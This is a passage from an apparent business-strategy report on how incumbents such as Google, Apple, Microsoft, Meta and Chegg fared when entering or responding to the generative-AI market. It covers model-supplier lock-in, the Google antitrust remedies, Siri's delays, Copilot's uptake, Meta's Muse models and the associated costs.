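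People will make an effort to get a product that is clearly better. In the office software example, the startup would win the sale if its assistant were worth more than $35 a month, because the added value over the free one would then exceed the $20 price. More than half of the organizations in Asoni and colleagues' survey that used a single AI system used ChatGPT, which did not come with anyone's office software. Distribution thus gives more protection to a firm that is slightly behind than to one that is far behind, and how far behind a firm can safely be depends on how much of the difference customers notice.

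A new product can also make an old channel less important. Suppose people ask 100 questions a day through search engines, and a company with the default position answers 90 of them. If 30 of the 100 questions move to chatbots, the company may still have its default position and 90% of the search market, but it answers only 63 of the original 100 questions. A company in this position should measure how often people look things up by any means, and what share of those lookups go through its own product.

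### Dependence on a rented model

A firm with many customers and no model of its own can rent one, but its supplier may gain bargaining power over time. Xu and colleagues model a company that builds an application on one developer's model and can later switch to a competitor's. As the company works with the first model, it learns the model's strengths and faults, which makes further work with that model cheaper.

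Suppose a firm would initially spend $10 million to adapt either of two competing models. After a year of using one, it can adapt that model's next version for $4 million, but adapting the competitor's would still cost $10 million. If the models are equally good, the supplier can charge up to $6 million more than its competitor without losing the firm as a customer. When this learning effect is strong, Xu and colleagues find that the supplier does best by charging a low price at the start, because the experience customers gain from early use makes them more likely to stay. A low introductory price therefore doesn't prove that a firm can stay independent.

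The supplier has less power if the firm's experience carries over to other models, and Xu and colleagues advise companies to work out how much of their experience would carry over. A firm can improve its position by keeping its own tests of answer quality and by writing software that works with several models. Its position is also stronger while several suppliers offer nearly equal models. That was the case when Korinek and Vipra described prices that barely covered running costs.

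A firm that owns its model doesn't depend on a supplier, but it may be tied to a worse product. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, combining the model developer with the company that builds the application raises their joint profit when learning about one particular model is valuable enough. When such learning matters little, combining them can reduce profit, because the firm gives up the chance to switch to a rival model that is cheaper to adapt. An established firm that can afford to train a model may therefore still do better by renting one, if it can change suppliers easily.

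### The Google search judgment

Regulators and courts can also limit how a firm uses its distribution. In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive agreements with browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers. Google was spending $26 billion a year on default positions, according to the ruling. The US District Court for the District of Columbia issued its remedies decision on September 2, 2025 (*United States v. Google LLC*, 2025).

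The court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting Google's app store, or stop them from offering a rival's AI product. It may still pay for Gemini to come preinstalled, but it can't make revenue-sharing payments depend on keeping the app in place for more than a year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results.

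Google kept Chrome, and the court did not require it to offer users a choice of search engine. The judge, Amit Mehta, found no proof that choice screens increase competition among search engines. His finding is consistent with the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, who estimated that a choice screen in Chrome would add just 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share.

Generative AI strongly influenced the decision. At the earlier trial, no witness described it as a near-term threat to search engines. By the time of the remedies hearing, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to get information they would once have used a search engine to find. The court concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines but "may yet prove to be game changers." It extended the remedies to AI products so that Google could not carry its dominance in search into the new market.

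Investment in AI also counted in Google's favor. Mehta noted that technology companies and startups were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that threatened search. But he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if the other remedies failed to restore competition, Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* reports.

The data sharing may help rivals less than it appears to. Allcott and colleagues estimated that if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, users would click on 24.8% of its results pages, up from 23.5%, though they call this part of their work speculative. The limits on exclusive deals probably matter more to an AI startup, because a phone maker can now take Google's money and still offer the startup's assistant.

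The US District Court for the District of Columbia entered its final judgment on December 5, 2025. Under the September opinion, most of the restrictions were to begin 60 days later, in early February 2026, and last six years. In an opinion issued with the judgment, the court limited the AI provisions to products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics. It rejected a broader definition that would have covered AI features in Gmail, Google Photos and Google Drive.

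The judgment therefore restricts some forms of integration much more than others. Google can't buy an exclusive place for Gemini on other companies' phones, but it can add AI to the email and storage services that people already use. The court also refused to bar Google from favoring its own products. A rival may now find it easier to get its assistant onto an Android phone than to match the access to other apps that Google can give Gemini.

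## Google and Apple: two late entrants with large user bases

Apple has the same power over the iPhone that Google has over Android, and both companies were late to release an assistant that could take advantage of that power. Google had invented much of the technology but was slow to turn it into a chatbot. Apple promised an assistant it could not yet build, and eventually based it on Google's models. Both could reach an enormous number of users, but only Google had strong AI research of its own, so comparing them gives a hint of what research adds.

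### Google before ChatGPT

In June 2017, eight Google researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly as a better way to translate between languages. Google adopted it fairly quickly, and by late 2019 was using a transformer-based model called BERT to interpret about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT improved the search results, but users did not interact with it directly.

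Google also had a chatbot called Meena, which its researchers described in January 2020. In May 2021 the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, by having it converse as Pluto and as a paper airplane, but did not release it to the public. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on both chatbots, left Google that year and founded Character.AI. In August 2022 Google opened a waiting list for a few restricted demonstrations of LaMDA.

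Google was therefore early to train large language models and to add them to an existing product, and was late only in releasing a chatbot. It was cautious partly because a search engine has more to lose from a made-up answer than a startup does, as Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022. A chatbot might also reduce Google's profit from search, and Chu and colleagues think this risk justified the wait.

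### A hurried response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google announced its answer, the LaMDA-based Bard, on February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, though another telescope had taken one in 2004. On February 8, after the mistake became news and Google held a disappointing press event, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

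That figure is a poor measure of what the delay cost, because it reflects investors' mood on a single day. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet's value passed $4 trillion in January 2026, so $100 billion would now be about 2.5% of the company. But the episode shows one drawback of being late. Hardly anyone would have cared if LaMDA had got a fact about a telescope wrong in 2021, but by 2023 Google was making its beginner's mistakes while everyone compared it with ChatGPT.

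Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on March 21, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared. Google could move that fast because it already had the model, but making the model as good as OpenAI's took longer.

In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Google Brain had produced the transformer, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. The two had run largely separate research programs for nine years. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the first Gemini models that December.

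| Step | Date | Time after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Google opens Bard to the public | March 2023 | 4 months |
| Google releases Gemini Ultra, its rival to GPT-4 | February 2024 | 14 months |
| Google adds AI Overviews to US search results | May 2024 | 17 months |
| Google releases Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 3 years |

Google suffered further embarrassment when its image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and its AI Overviews recommended glue as a pizza topping. It paused the image generator and limited AI Overviews but kept them in search, and by mid-2025 they had 2 billion monthly users. By January 2026, Kahn and Nolan ranked Gemini 3 among the most capable models on the market.

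### Google's position in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion, 12% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release, it was $39.5 billion. This growth of 60% in four years, or about 12.5% a year, is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots would quickly draw users away from Google's search engine.

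Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest annual rate in five years, and credited Google's investment in AI. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on ads grew by 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the price of each click rose 4%. Together, these increases account for the 12% growth in revenue. Growth in ad clicks may be slowing because AI-written answers satisfy some people before they reach an ad, or because more searches are of a kind that never attracted advertisers, such as homework questions.

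The Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI usually counts weekly users, and ChatGPT already had more than 800 million of them in January. Someone who opens Gemini once a month counts toward Google's total but would appear in only one week's count, so we can't tell from these totals which app people rely on more.

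Google's models rank at or near the top, depending on the test. Its Carbon model led one AI index in late October, according to Rijo, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was soon 8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on Epoch AI's index.

Google has also found a large business that doesn't depend on its own chatbot. Its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.71 billion, and the cloud division's operating income tripled to $11.12 billion. Alphabet's net income fell 24%, largely because shares it owns in other companies lost value, but its operating income rose 30%.

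### What the delay cost Google

Google lost far less by entering late than the full value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the highest conceivable estimate. Both companies built on the transformer, and investors valued them at a total of about $1.8 trillion in the spring of 2026. But an earlier Google chatbot would not have stopped other companies from building better ones, and Google owns part of Anthropic and earns money by renting it computers.

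A more plausible loss is that millions of people formed the habit of using ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has noted that many people treat ChatGPT and AI as the same thing, much as people once said "google" for any web search. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, some of them might have formed the habit of using Google's chatbot instead. The growth of the Gemini app suggests that this loss is not permanent, though many Gemini users probably also use ChatGPT.

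Part of the cost of Google's delay was the reported $2.7 billion it paid in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and De Freitas. Google might have kept both for much less if it had released their chatbot.

The delay also saved money, since Google kept earning its full profit from search while OpenAI paid to find out whether people wanted a chatbot. Nobody can say whether the delay was a net loss without an estimate of what Google would have earned from an earlier chatbot.

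### Why Google could catch up

Google did much better than the late incumbent in the illustration of passing disruption, most likely because it had started learning the technology years before ChatGPT appeared. It had a working chatbot to turn into Bard and researchers who understood why the technology worked. It had also used its own AI chips since 2015, and Kahn and Nolan note that these may be cheaper and faster than Nvidia's for running models.

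Google's research looks like a very large version of the pilot in Tewari's model. But the company learned less from it about serving the public, because research could not show in advance how millions of people would use a chatbot. This may be why Google kept making embarrassing mistakes for more than a year after Bard's launch.

A firm hoping to repeat Google's recovery would need a similar head start in research. Many established companies lack one, and Apple's was much smaller.

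### What Apple promised for Siri

Apple was early to voice assistants, putting Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, three years before Amazon introduced Alexa. But the original Siri mostly matched spoken requests to a limited set of tasks its developers had prepared, and building it did little to help Apple build an assistant around a language model.

In June 2024, Apple previewed a Siri that would understand a user's personal situation, see what was on the screen and control apps. In the demonstration, an iPhone user asked about their mother's flight and their lunch plans, and Siri found the answers in email and messages, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026). That fall Apple advertised the feature in a commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey, which it later had to withdraw because it had no such product to sell (Gizmodo, 2026).

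Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025. According to remarks quoted by Willison (2025), an Apple manager told staff that the features worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time, and that competitors might have released them in that state or worse.

Such a failure rate is a serious problem for an assistant that carries out tasks in several steps. Suppose Siri has to find an email, read the arrival time and work out when the user should leave. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. A search engine that is wrong as often can show other results on the same page.

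Customers sued Apple for false advertising, and it agreed to pay $250 million to settle the case, MacRumors reported. Apple takes in that much revenue in less than five hours. The harm to its reputation may have been greater. Seitz (2025) argued in *Siri's Growing Pains* that the delay left people more dissatisfied with Siri and strengthened the impression that Apple was falling behind.

Much of this cost came from announcing the product too soon. If Apple had waited to announce it, the company would still have been late, but iPhone 16 buyers could not have sued over its advertisements.

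### Apple's explanation of the delay

In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had built a working first version of the new Siri but could not make it reliable enough, and had moved to a different design. A year later Mike Rockwell, who had since taken charge of Siri, said Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

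This account is a little flattering to Apple because it attributes the delay to high standards. But it also fits the assumption in *Disruptive Timing* that an incumbent loses its experience with an old technology when it switches to a new one. Apple first tried to keep part of its existing technology, which delayed it.

Outsiders have suggested other causes. Willison thought it must be much harder to get reliable results from models small enough to run on a phone. Hamza Mudassir, who teaches strategy at Cambridge, told Kahn and Nolan that power use and heat might be limiting Apple. Both problems would stem from Apple's wish to keep personal data on the device, and a company that runs everything in a data center wouldn't face them.

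The delays continued after the redesign. Apple had publicly promised the new Siri for 2026 without giving a more specific date, but it was reportedly aiming for a spring release with iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system. Testing then revealed new problems, and Apple considered moving some features to later updates, according to BGR's *Some Advanced Siri Features May Be Delayed Until iOS 27*. At the end of March, the features were still missing from the test version of iOS 26.5, as MacRumors reported in *New Siri Features Absent From iOS 26.5 Beta* (2026).

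### The agreement with Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini technology would support Apple's AI features, including the new Siri. Apple said it had chosen Google's technology as "the most capable foundation" for its own models. The companies did not disclose the price or length of the deal, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. The agreement is not exclusive, so Apple can keep using OpenAI's models.

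A billion dollars a year is a small sum for Apple, about 67 cents for each of the world's roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users. If Google still pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Safari, it pays Apple twenty times as much as it receives.

The payments run in opposite directions because search and assistants earn money differently. Google can show an ad when someone searches in Safari, so it pays Apple for the opportunity. When someone asks Siri a question, there is usually no ad to cover the cost of computing. This could change if assistants start handling purchases. Kahn and Nolan suggest that Google might eventually get a share of the revenue from shopping through Siri.

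Observers disagree about whether Apple is renting a model or building one. Gizmodo described the model behind Siri as essentially rented, while HotHardware's *Apple's Big Siri Overhaul Reportedly Trips Up In Testing* describes a deal in which Apple uses Gemini to train its own models. The second description fits better with the review by Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who found that Siri AI mainly runs on AFM 3 Cloud, one of the Apple Foundation Models.

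The distinction matters if the companies end their partnership. A firm that rents a model loses its assistant when the supplier cuts off access. A firm that trained its own model with the supplier's help might keep the current version, depending on the contract, but would struggle to make the next one as good. Because AI models become outdated quickly, it would have perhaps a year to find another supplier or improve its own research.

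Google is an awkward supplier for Apple because Android competes with the iPhone. Apple forbids its partners to train on its users' data, which limits what Google can learn, but a supplier can learn about a customer's plans in other ways. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI, which is developing a device it hopes will rival the phone, had a good view of Siri's abilities while Siri depended on ChatGPT. Google may now have a similar view of Apple.

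Apple had depended on Google before. It never built a search engine, and its sales did not visibly suffer. It has also bought important parts, such as chips, from partners before learning to make its own. The agreement with Google lets Apple either keep using a partner's models or switch to its own later, though its continued work on its own models suggests that it doesn't want to rely on a partner indefinitely.

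### The release of Siri AI

Apple released the new assistant, now called Siri AI, on September 14, 2026, in beta and in English only, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). The release came 27 months after the preview, eight months after the agreement with Google and almost four years after ChatGPT launched.

A firm that rents AI from a supplier may still need months to bring it into use. Apple needed eight months because it had to make its assistant work with people's private messages and control dozens of functions on several kinds of device, and no supplier could do that work for it.

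People who wanted Siri AI had to turn it on and join a waiting list. While Siri AI was still in testing, 9to5Mac suggested that Apple was using the list to judge how much server capacity it would need. A week after the release, many people were still waiting, according to MacDailyNews' *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (2026).

Waiting lists are a problem of wide distribution. A startup can add computers as its audience grows, but a phone maker can reach its whole audience with one update. Apple would have to answer a billion questions if 200 million people each asked five on the first day.

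Apple also gave up much of the benefit of a default. It asked people to choose, which had made almost no difference in the search engine experiment, and then made many of them wait. That was probably sensible for an unfinished product, but it means the release doesn't show the full effect Apple's distribution can have.

Apple's distribution has not reached every market either. Siri AI is not available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, which Apple attributes on its *macOS 27* page to the Digital Markets Act. The act requires the largest platforms to give rivals access to some of the features their own products use. Apple has an interest in blaming a law it dislikes, but the dispute shows that regulators can challenge a phone maker's control over what an assistant may do.

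### How good Siri AI is

The reviews that Tsai (2026) collected in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* were mixed but better than Siri's reputation. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch had barely used Siri for years but now used it repeatedly for complicated requests. David Pogue, a technology writer, thought Siri could replace most Google searches and conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Cunningham found Siri so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI answers that it was barely worth remarking on. This suggested to him both how far behind Apple had been and how far it had caught up.

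Federico Viticci of MacStories thought Siri AI's underlying models were worse than the competition's, and he could not imagine using it instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. The Siri app reminded him of the best chatbot design of two years earlier. It had no agent mode, so he kept using his other agents. Yet he came to like Siri AI because it could do things inside apps that no other company's agent could.

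His review supports the argument that integration can make up for a weaker model, at least in simple tasks. That protection is limited, since he uses Siri for what only Siri can do and ChatGPT for harder questions. If agents from other companies gained the same access to apps, Apple would have to compete on quality.

Apple has continued to improve the assistant. On November 3 it gave developers a test version of iOS 27.3 in which Siri AI can complete tasks in 15 Apple apps, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Gets More Capable in iOS 27.3* (2026). In Mail, for instance, it can unsubscribe users from mailing lists and take back a message they have just sent. Two days later, MacRumors' *Siri AI Waitlist Now Limited to Times of 'High Demand,' Says Apple* (2026) reported that Apple now used the waiting list only when demand was high.

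Users also continued to complain about Siri AI. On November 9, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) described a shopper who asked Siri AI to read out the remaining items on a grocery list and got home to find it had left some out. Others said it failed to turn on lights or understand their accents, and some preferred the old Siri, which Apple still offers as Siri Classic. These complaints came from Reddit, where unhappy customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, so they do not show how often Siri AI fails. But they concern simple tasks, and Apple had still not announced when the beta would end.

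### iPhone sales during the delay

Apple's sales grew between the preview and the release, which suggests that customers did not care greatly about Siri. The table uses the July to September quarter of each year, which usually includes a new iPhone's first days on sale.

| Quarter ending in September | iPhone revenue | Growth from a year earlier | State of the new Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $43.8 billion | 3% | not announced |
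| 2024 | $46.2 billion | 6% | previewed in June |
| 2025 | $49.0 billion | 6% | postponed in March |
| 2026 | $57.6 billion | 17.5% | in beta from September 14 |

The 2026 figure comes from *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026). Siri AI can't have caused much of that year's growth, because Apple released it only 12 days before the quarter ended and many people were on the waiting list. The new phones are a more likely cause. For the full fiscal year, Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion and more active devices than ever.

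Apple's results had some weak spots, though these have no obvious connection to Siri. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that sales in China fell more than $1 billion short of analysts' estimates and that Apple's overall growth had slowed from the previous quarter.

These figures show that Apple kept its phone customers, but they don't measure how much of those customers' attention it kept. Someone who buys a new iPhone and uses it to ask ChatGPT every question still counts as a loyal customer in Apple's accounts.

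### The two companies compared

| | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| How late | 4 months after ChatGPT with a chatbot, and about 3 years to reach the front | Nearly 4 years after ChatGPT with a comparable assistant, still in beta |
| Own research or rented model | Own research, chips and models | Own models built with Google's Gemini technology |
| Spending | About $91 billion of capital spending in 2025, and $1.08 trillion of future commitments by September 2026 | About $13 billion of capital spending in fiscal 2025, plus a reported $1 billion a year to Google |
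| Users kept | Search revenue up 60% in four years, and 1 billion Gemini users | A record number of active devices, but no count of Siri AI users in its results |
| Dependence on a rival | Pays Apple for access to iPhone users, but needs nobody else's model | Depends on the maker of Android for an important part of Siri |

The spending figures include much that is unrelated to chatbots. Google's data centers also serve cloud customers, and Apple's total includes equipment for making phones. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that Apple chose a much cheaper strategy.

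Apple had more time to respond because chatbots threatened it less directly. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question may not ask Google, but people who like ChatGPT still need a phone to use it on, so a better chatbot makes an iPhone more useful. An established firm can assess its own business by asking whether customers who adopt the new product will need the old one more or less.

Apple's delay would look more dangerous if agents worked just as well without an iPhone, a possibility Eddy Cue raised in court. Apple's control over apps would then matter more than its sales record.

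Google's heavier spending has given it models and chips that it can sell to other companies, including Apple, while Apple's AI mainly helps it sell devices. If AI becomes a large business in its own right, Apple will have kept its customers but missed most of that business. If AI instead becomes a cheap part that every phone maker can buy, Apple will have saved a great deal of money.

### Why the two cases prove little about other firms

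Google and Apple could survive mistakes that would have ruined a smaller company. Apple's $250 million settlement would have equaled a quarter of a year's revenue for a firm with $1 billion in annual sales. Apple also returned $28 billion to its shareholders in the September quarter, 28 times the reported annual Gemini fee. A company that had to borrow to rebuild its assistant might not have been able to start again after the first design failed.

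Neither company's history shows what would have happened if it had entered earlier. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, it might have prevented ChatGPT's rise, or its errors might have caused a scandal that made every large company more cautious. Apple might have sold even more phones with a good assistant in 2024.

Samsung offers a rough comparison for Apple. It put Google's AI on its Galaxy phones in January 2024, more than two and a half years before Apple released Siri AI, yet Apple shipped more phones than Samsung in 2025. This suggests that AI features did not decide which phone most people bought. But the two companies differ in their prices, their software and the countries where they sell most, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

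Apple's recovery also depended on Google's. Apple could base Siri on Gemini because Google had caught up with OpenAI. If Google had failed, Apple might have had to rely more on OpenAI, whose chief executive calls Apple its main long-term rival. A late firm that plans to rent a model therefore needs at least one good supplier that would rather sell to it than take its customers.

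## Early entrants that were overtaken, and a second entry

Google and Apple entered late and kept their customers, while several firms that moved sooner got no lasting protection from their early start. Microsoft, Meta and Character.AI were each early to some part of AI and still got into trouble. The education company Chegg announced its own AI product within five months of ChatGPT's release and still lost about half its subscribers over the next two years.

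### Microsoft's coding assistant

GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, previewed Copilot in June 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT appeared. Copilot suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, using a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested. Microsoft also owned Visual Studio Code, one of the most popular code editors, so it had an early product, a leading supplier and excellent distribution.

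The main rivals, Cursor and Claude Code, came later. Cursor, from the startup Anysphere, is a code editor designed around AI. Claude Code, from Anthropic, is an agent that can take on a whole programming task.

| Date | GitHub Copilot | Cursor and Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | goes on sale at $10 a month | neither exists |
| April 2024 | 1.8 million paying subscribers | Cursor is about a year old |
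| October and November 2025 | more than 26 million users | each reaches about $1 billion of annualized revenue |
| January and February 2026 | 4.7 million paying subscribers | Claude Code passes $2.5 billion of annualized revenue |
| July 2026 | 50 million users | |

The Copilot user counts come from VectorShift's summary of Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call and from Microsoft (2026). GitHub told reporters in 2025 that it was counting everyone who had ever used the product, so the counts make Copilot look more dominant than it was.

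Microsoft doesn't publish Copilot's revenue in dollars, but we can estimate it roughly. If the 4.7 million subscribers in January 2026 paid between $10 and $19 a month, the prices of the basic individual and business plans, Copilot was earning between $560 million and $1.1 billion a year. Some customers pay more for larger plans, and others get discounts. Even so, Claude Code was probably earning at least twice as much within a year of its first release, while Copilot had been on sale for three and a half years.

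One reason is that programmers began to want more than code completion, where Copilot led. Cursor could edit several files at once, and Claude Code could write a program, run it and fix the errors. Microsoft added similar features only after these competitors had. Until October 2024, it had also offered only OpenAI's models in Copilot, although many programmers had come to prefer Claude for coding.

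Microsoft's distribution did little to stop programmers from switching to Cursor, which Anysphere built from the code of Visual Studio Code. Microsoft had published that code for anyone to use, so a programmer could install Cursor in a few minutes and keep the same layout, keyboard shortcuts and most add-ons. In Teece's terms, Visual Studio Code was a valuable complementary asset, but Microsoft had let rivals copy it.

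The early start still helped Microsoft. The company reported that Copilot's revenue grew by more than 60% from one quarter to the next in mid-2026, after GitHub began charging for heavy use. GitHub also earns money from programmers who prefer a rival's assistant, because they still need somewhere to keep their code. By October, AI agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on the site, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). GitHub was rebuilding part of its system to cope with this traffic.

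GitHub existed long before Copilot, however, so Microsoft would probably be hosting these agents even if it had never released its own assistant. Copilot's early lead brought in millions of subscribers, but Microsoft's safest position in the market comes from GitHub, the older business.

### Copilot in Office

Microsoft announced an assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs in March 2023 and began selling it to large companies that November for $30 per employee per month. It could sell to hundreds of millions of business users, none of whom had to install anything from an unfamiliar supplier.

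Uptake was slow at first. Two years after the launch, Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analysis firm that follows the company, noted that Microsoft had not disclosed sales figures for the product. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats, or about one for every 30 of its more than 450 million business subscriptions. By July it had more than 30 million. Microsoft also reported adding more than twice as many seats in the most recent quarter as in the quarter before, so at least two thirds of the increase since January came in that quarter.

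The acceleration followed improvements to the product. By Microsoft's own figures, user satisfaction scores doubled over three quarters, and the average number of conversations per user nearly doubled in a year. A paid seat does not necessarily mean a regular user, especially now that Microsoft has begun selling Copilot in a bundle with its security software. But Microsoft says daily users also rose nearly 50% in the following quarter, though Millward (2026) notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the company gave no new total.

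This history supports the case for waiting, though Microsoft did not wait. For about two years it sold an assistant that few customers wanted at $30 a month, but customers kept paying for Office. Microsoft's total business subscriptions were still growing by 5% or 6% a year in 2026. If Microsoft had launched the same assistant two years later, it might have lost few Office customers, but it would have had less time to learn what was wrong with the assistant.

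Microsoft's distribution gave it time to improve the product but didn't make customers buy it. The difference between Office and GitHub may arise because Office is harder to leave. A programmer can change editors alone in an afternoon, whereas a company that leaves Office has to move everyone's documents, email and calendars.

Microsoft now plans to follow in AI models too. It says it aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. A follower can tolerate this delay if it can sell customers another company's best model in the meantime, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

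### How Meta lost its lead

Meta was an early leader in open-weight models. It released the first Llama model in February 2023, and in July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed models. Nine months later Meta released Llama 4, to general disappointment. A specially tuned, unreleased version from Meta had ranked near the top of LM Arena, but the version people could download ranked far lower.

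Meta's earlier lead gave it little protection, partly because of how it had entered the market. Developers who built on Llama did not pay Meta and could switch to Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models without permission. A company that sells a closed model has revenue and contracts to slow its decline.

Mark Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice that April. One of them, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, followed a 44-minute call with a long memo (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Wang advised that a few excellent researchers mattered more than a large team, and that Meta should be willing to start again. In June 2025, Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, hired Wang, and put its AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It cut about 600 jobs from the division in October.

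Meta's offers to researchers became famous. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim Meta's executives called misleading. One 24-year-old researcher reportedly accepted about $250 million over four years. Later that year, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that pay for AI staff would be the second-largest cause of higher costs in 2026, after computing, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*.

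### How good the Muse models are

Meta released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. On Epoch AI's index, it was two months behind the leaders. Llama 4 had been about seven months behind when it came out a year earlier, so Meta had made about 17 months of the leaders' progress in 12 months, or 1.4 times their speed.

Meta followed on October 12 with Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. The testing company Artificial Analysis described the new models as "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models." *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reported that another tester, Vals, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other tests. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told Forlini that Meta had caught up "like overnight."

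Some users were less impressed and suspected that Meta had tuned the model to do well on tests. In one informal trial, a user asked it to program a picture of a lava lamp and got a red cylinder, according to *亚历山大王首次自曝*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Wang replied that Meta had aimed for practical tasks, not showy demonstrations. The suspicion is understandable after the Llama 4 episode, but one informal trial is weak evidence against results from two independent testers.

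Meta has also found users quickly. It launched a personal agent, also called Muse, in the United States on September 8, and on October 21 Zuckerberg reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). For comparison, Facebook had about 205 million daily users in those two countries at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the figure. An account is a weaker sign of use than a daily visit, and some people abandon popular new apps after trying them. Still, few startups could have reached so many people in six weeks.

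### The price of catching up

After Zuckerberg's first calls in April 2025, Meta took 12 months to get within two months of the frontier and 18 months to release a model that independent testers placed near the top. The cost is harder to estimate because the same data centers also run Meta's advertising and social networks.

The lowest reasonable figure counts only what Meta clearly bought to re-enter. Its stake in Scale AI cost $14.3 billion. Fifty researchers at the rate Meta reportedly paid the 24-year-old would cost about $3 billion a year, though that rate is almost certainly too high for an average. The total over 18 months is therefore less than $20 billion.

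The highest figure includes all the growth in Meta's capital spending. Meta spent $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Its spending over 2025 and 2026 would be $129 billion to $139 billion more than if it had kept to the 2024 rate. With the stake and the salaries, the total is about $150 billion.

The lower figure is too low because it leaves out computers the researchers needed for training, and the higher one is too high because it includes computers Meta would have bought for its older products. Much of the equipment will also remain useful for years, and the stake in Scale AI may still be worth something. Still, the figures suggest that the widely reported salaries were a small part of the cost, and that a firm hoping to copy Meta's recovery should worry more about paying for computers.

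The spending has used up Meta's spare cash. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $15.5 billion higher than a year earlier, and its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Witman recounts that Susan Li warned Wang at the end of 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

Even if Muse succeeds, it won't quickly cover Meta's spending either. If all 10 million Muse users took the $20 monthly plan, they would bring in $2.4 billion a year, less than 2% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, and many of them use the free version. Zuckerberg expects large profits from Muse only in several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. An agent that shops for people could also disrupt the advertising business that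 funds it, as Wallace (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*.

Meta's experience is a best case for most firms. Meta had trained large models for years, it owned data centers, and its other businesses were growing fast enough to pay for a second attempt. A company that had never trained a model would probably need more than 18 months, and few such companies could spend even the lower amount without borrowing.

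### Chegg

Chegg sold students answers and step-by-step solutions to homework questions for about $16 a month. On April 17, 2023, four and a half months after ChatGPT's release, it announced CheggMate, a tutor built with OpenAI's GPT-4. Chegg was not slow to respond, since Google had taken almost as long to open Bard to the public.

Two weeks later, Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers. The company's shares lost almost half their value the next day. Chegg had 5.1 million subscribers in the first quarter of 2023, 4.7 million a year later and 3.2 million the year after that. By the second quarter of 2025 it had 2.6 million, 40% fewer than in the same quarter of 2024.

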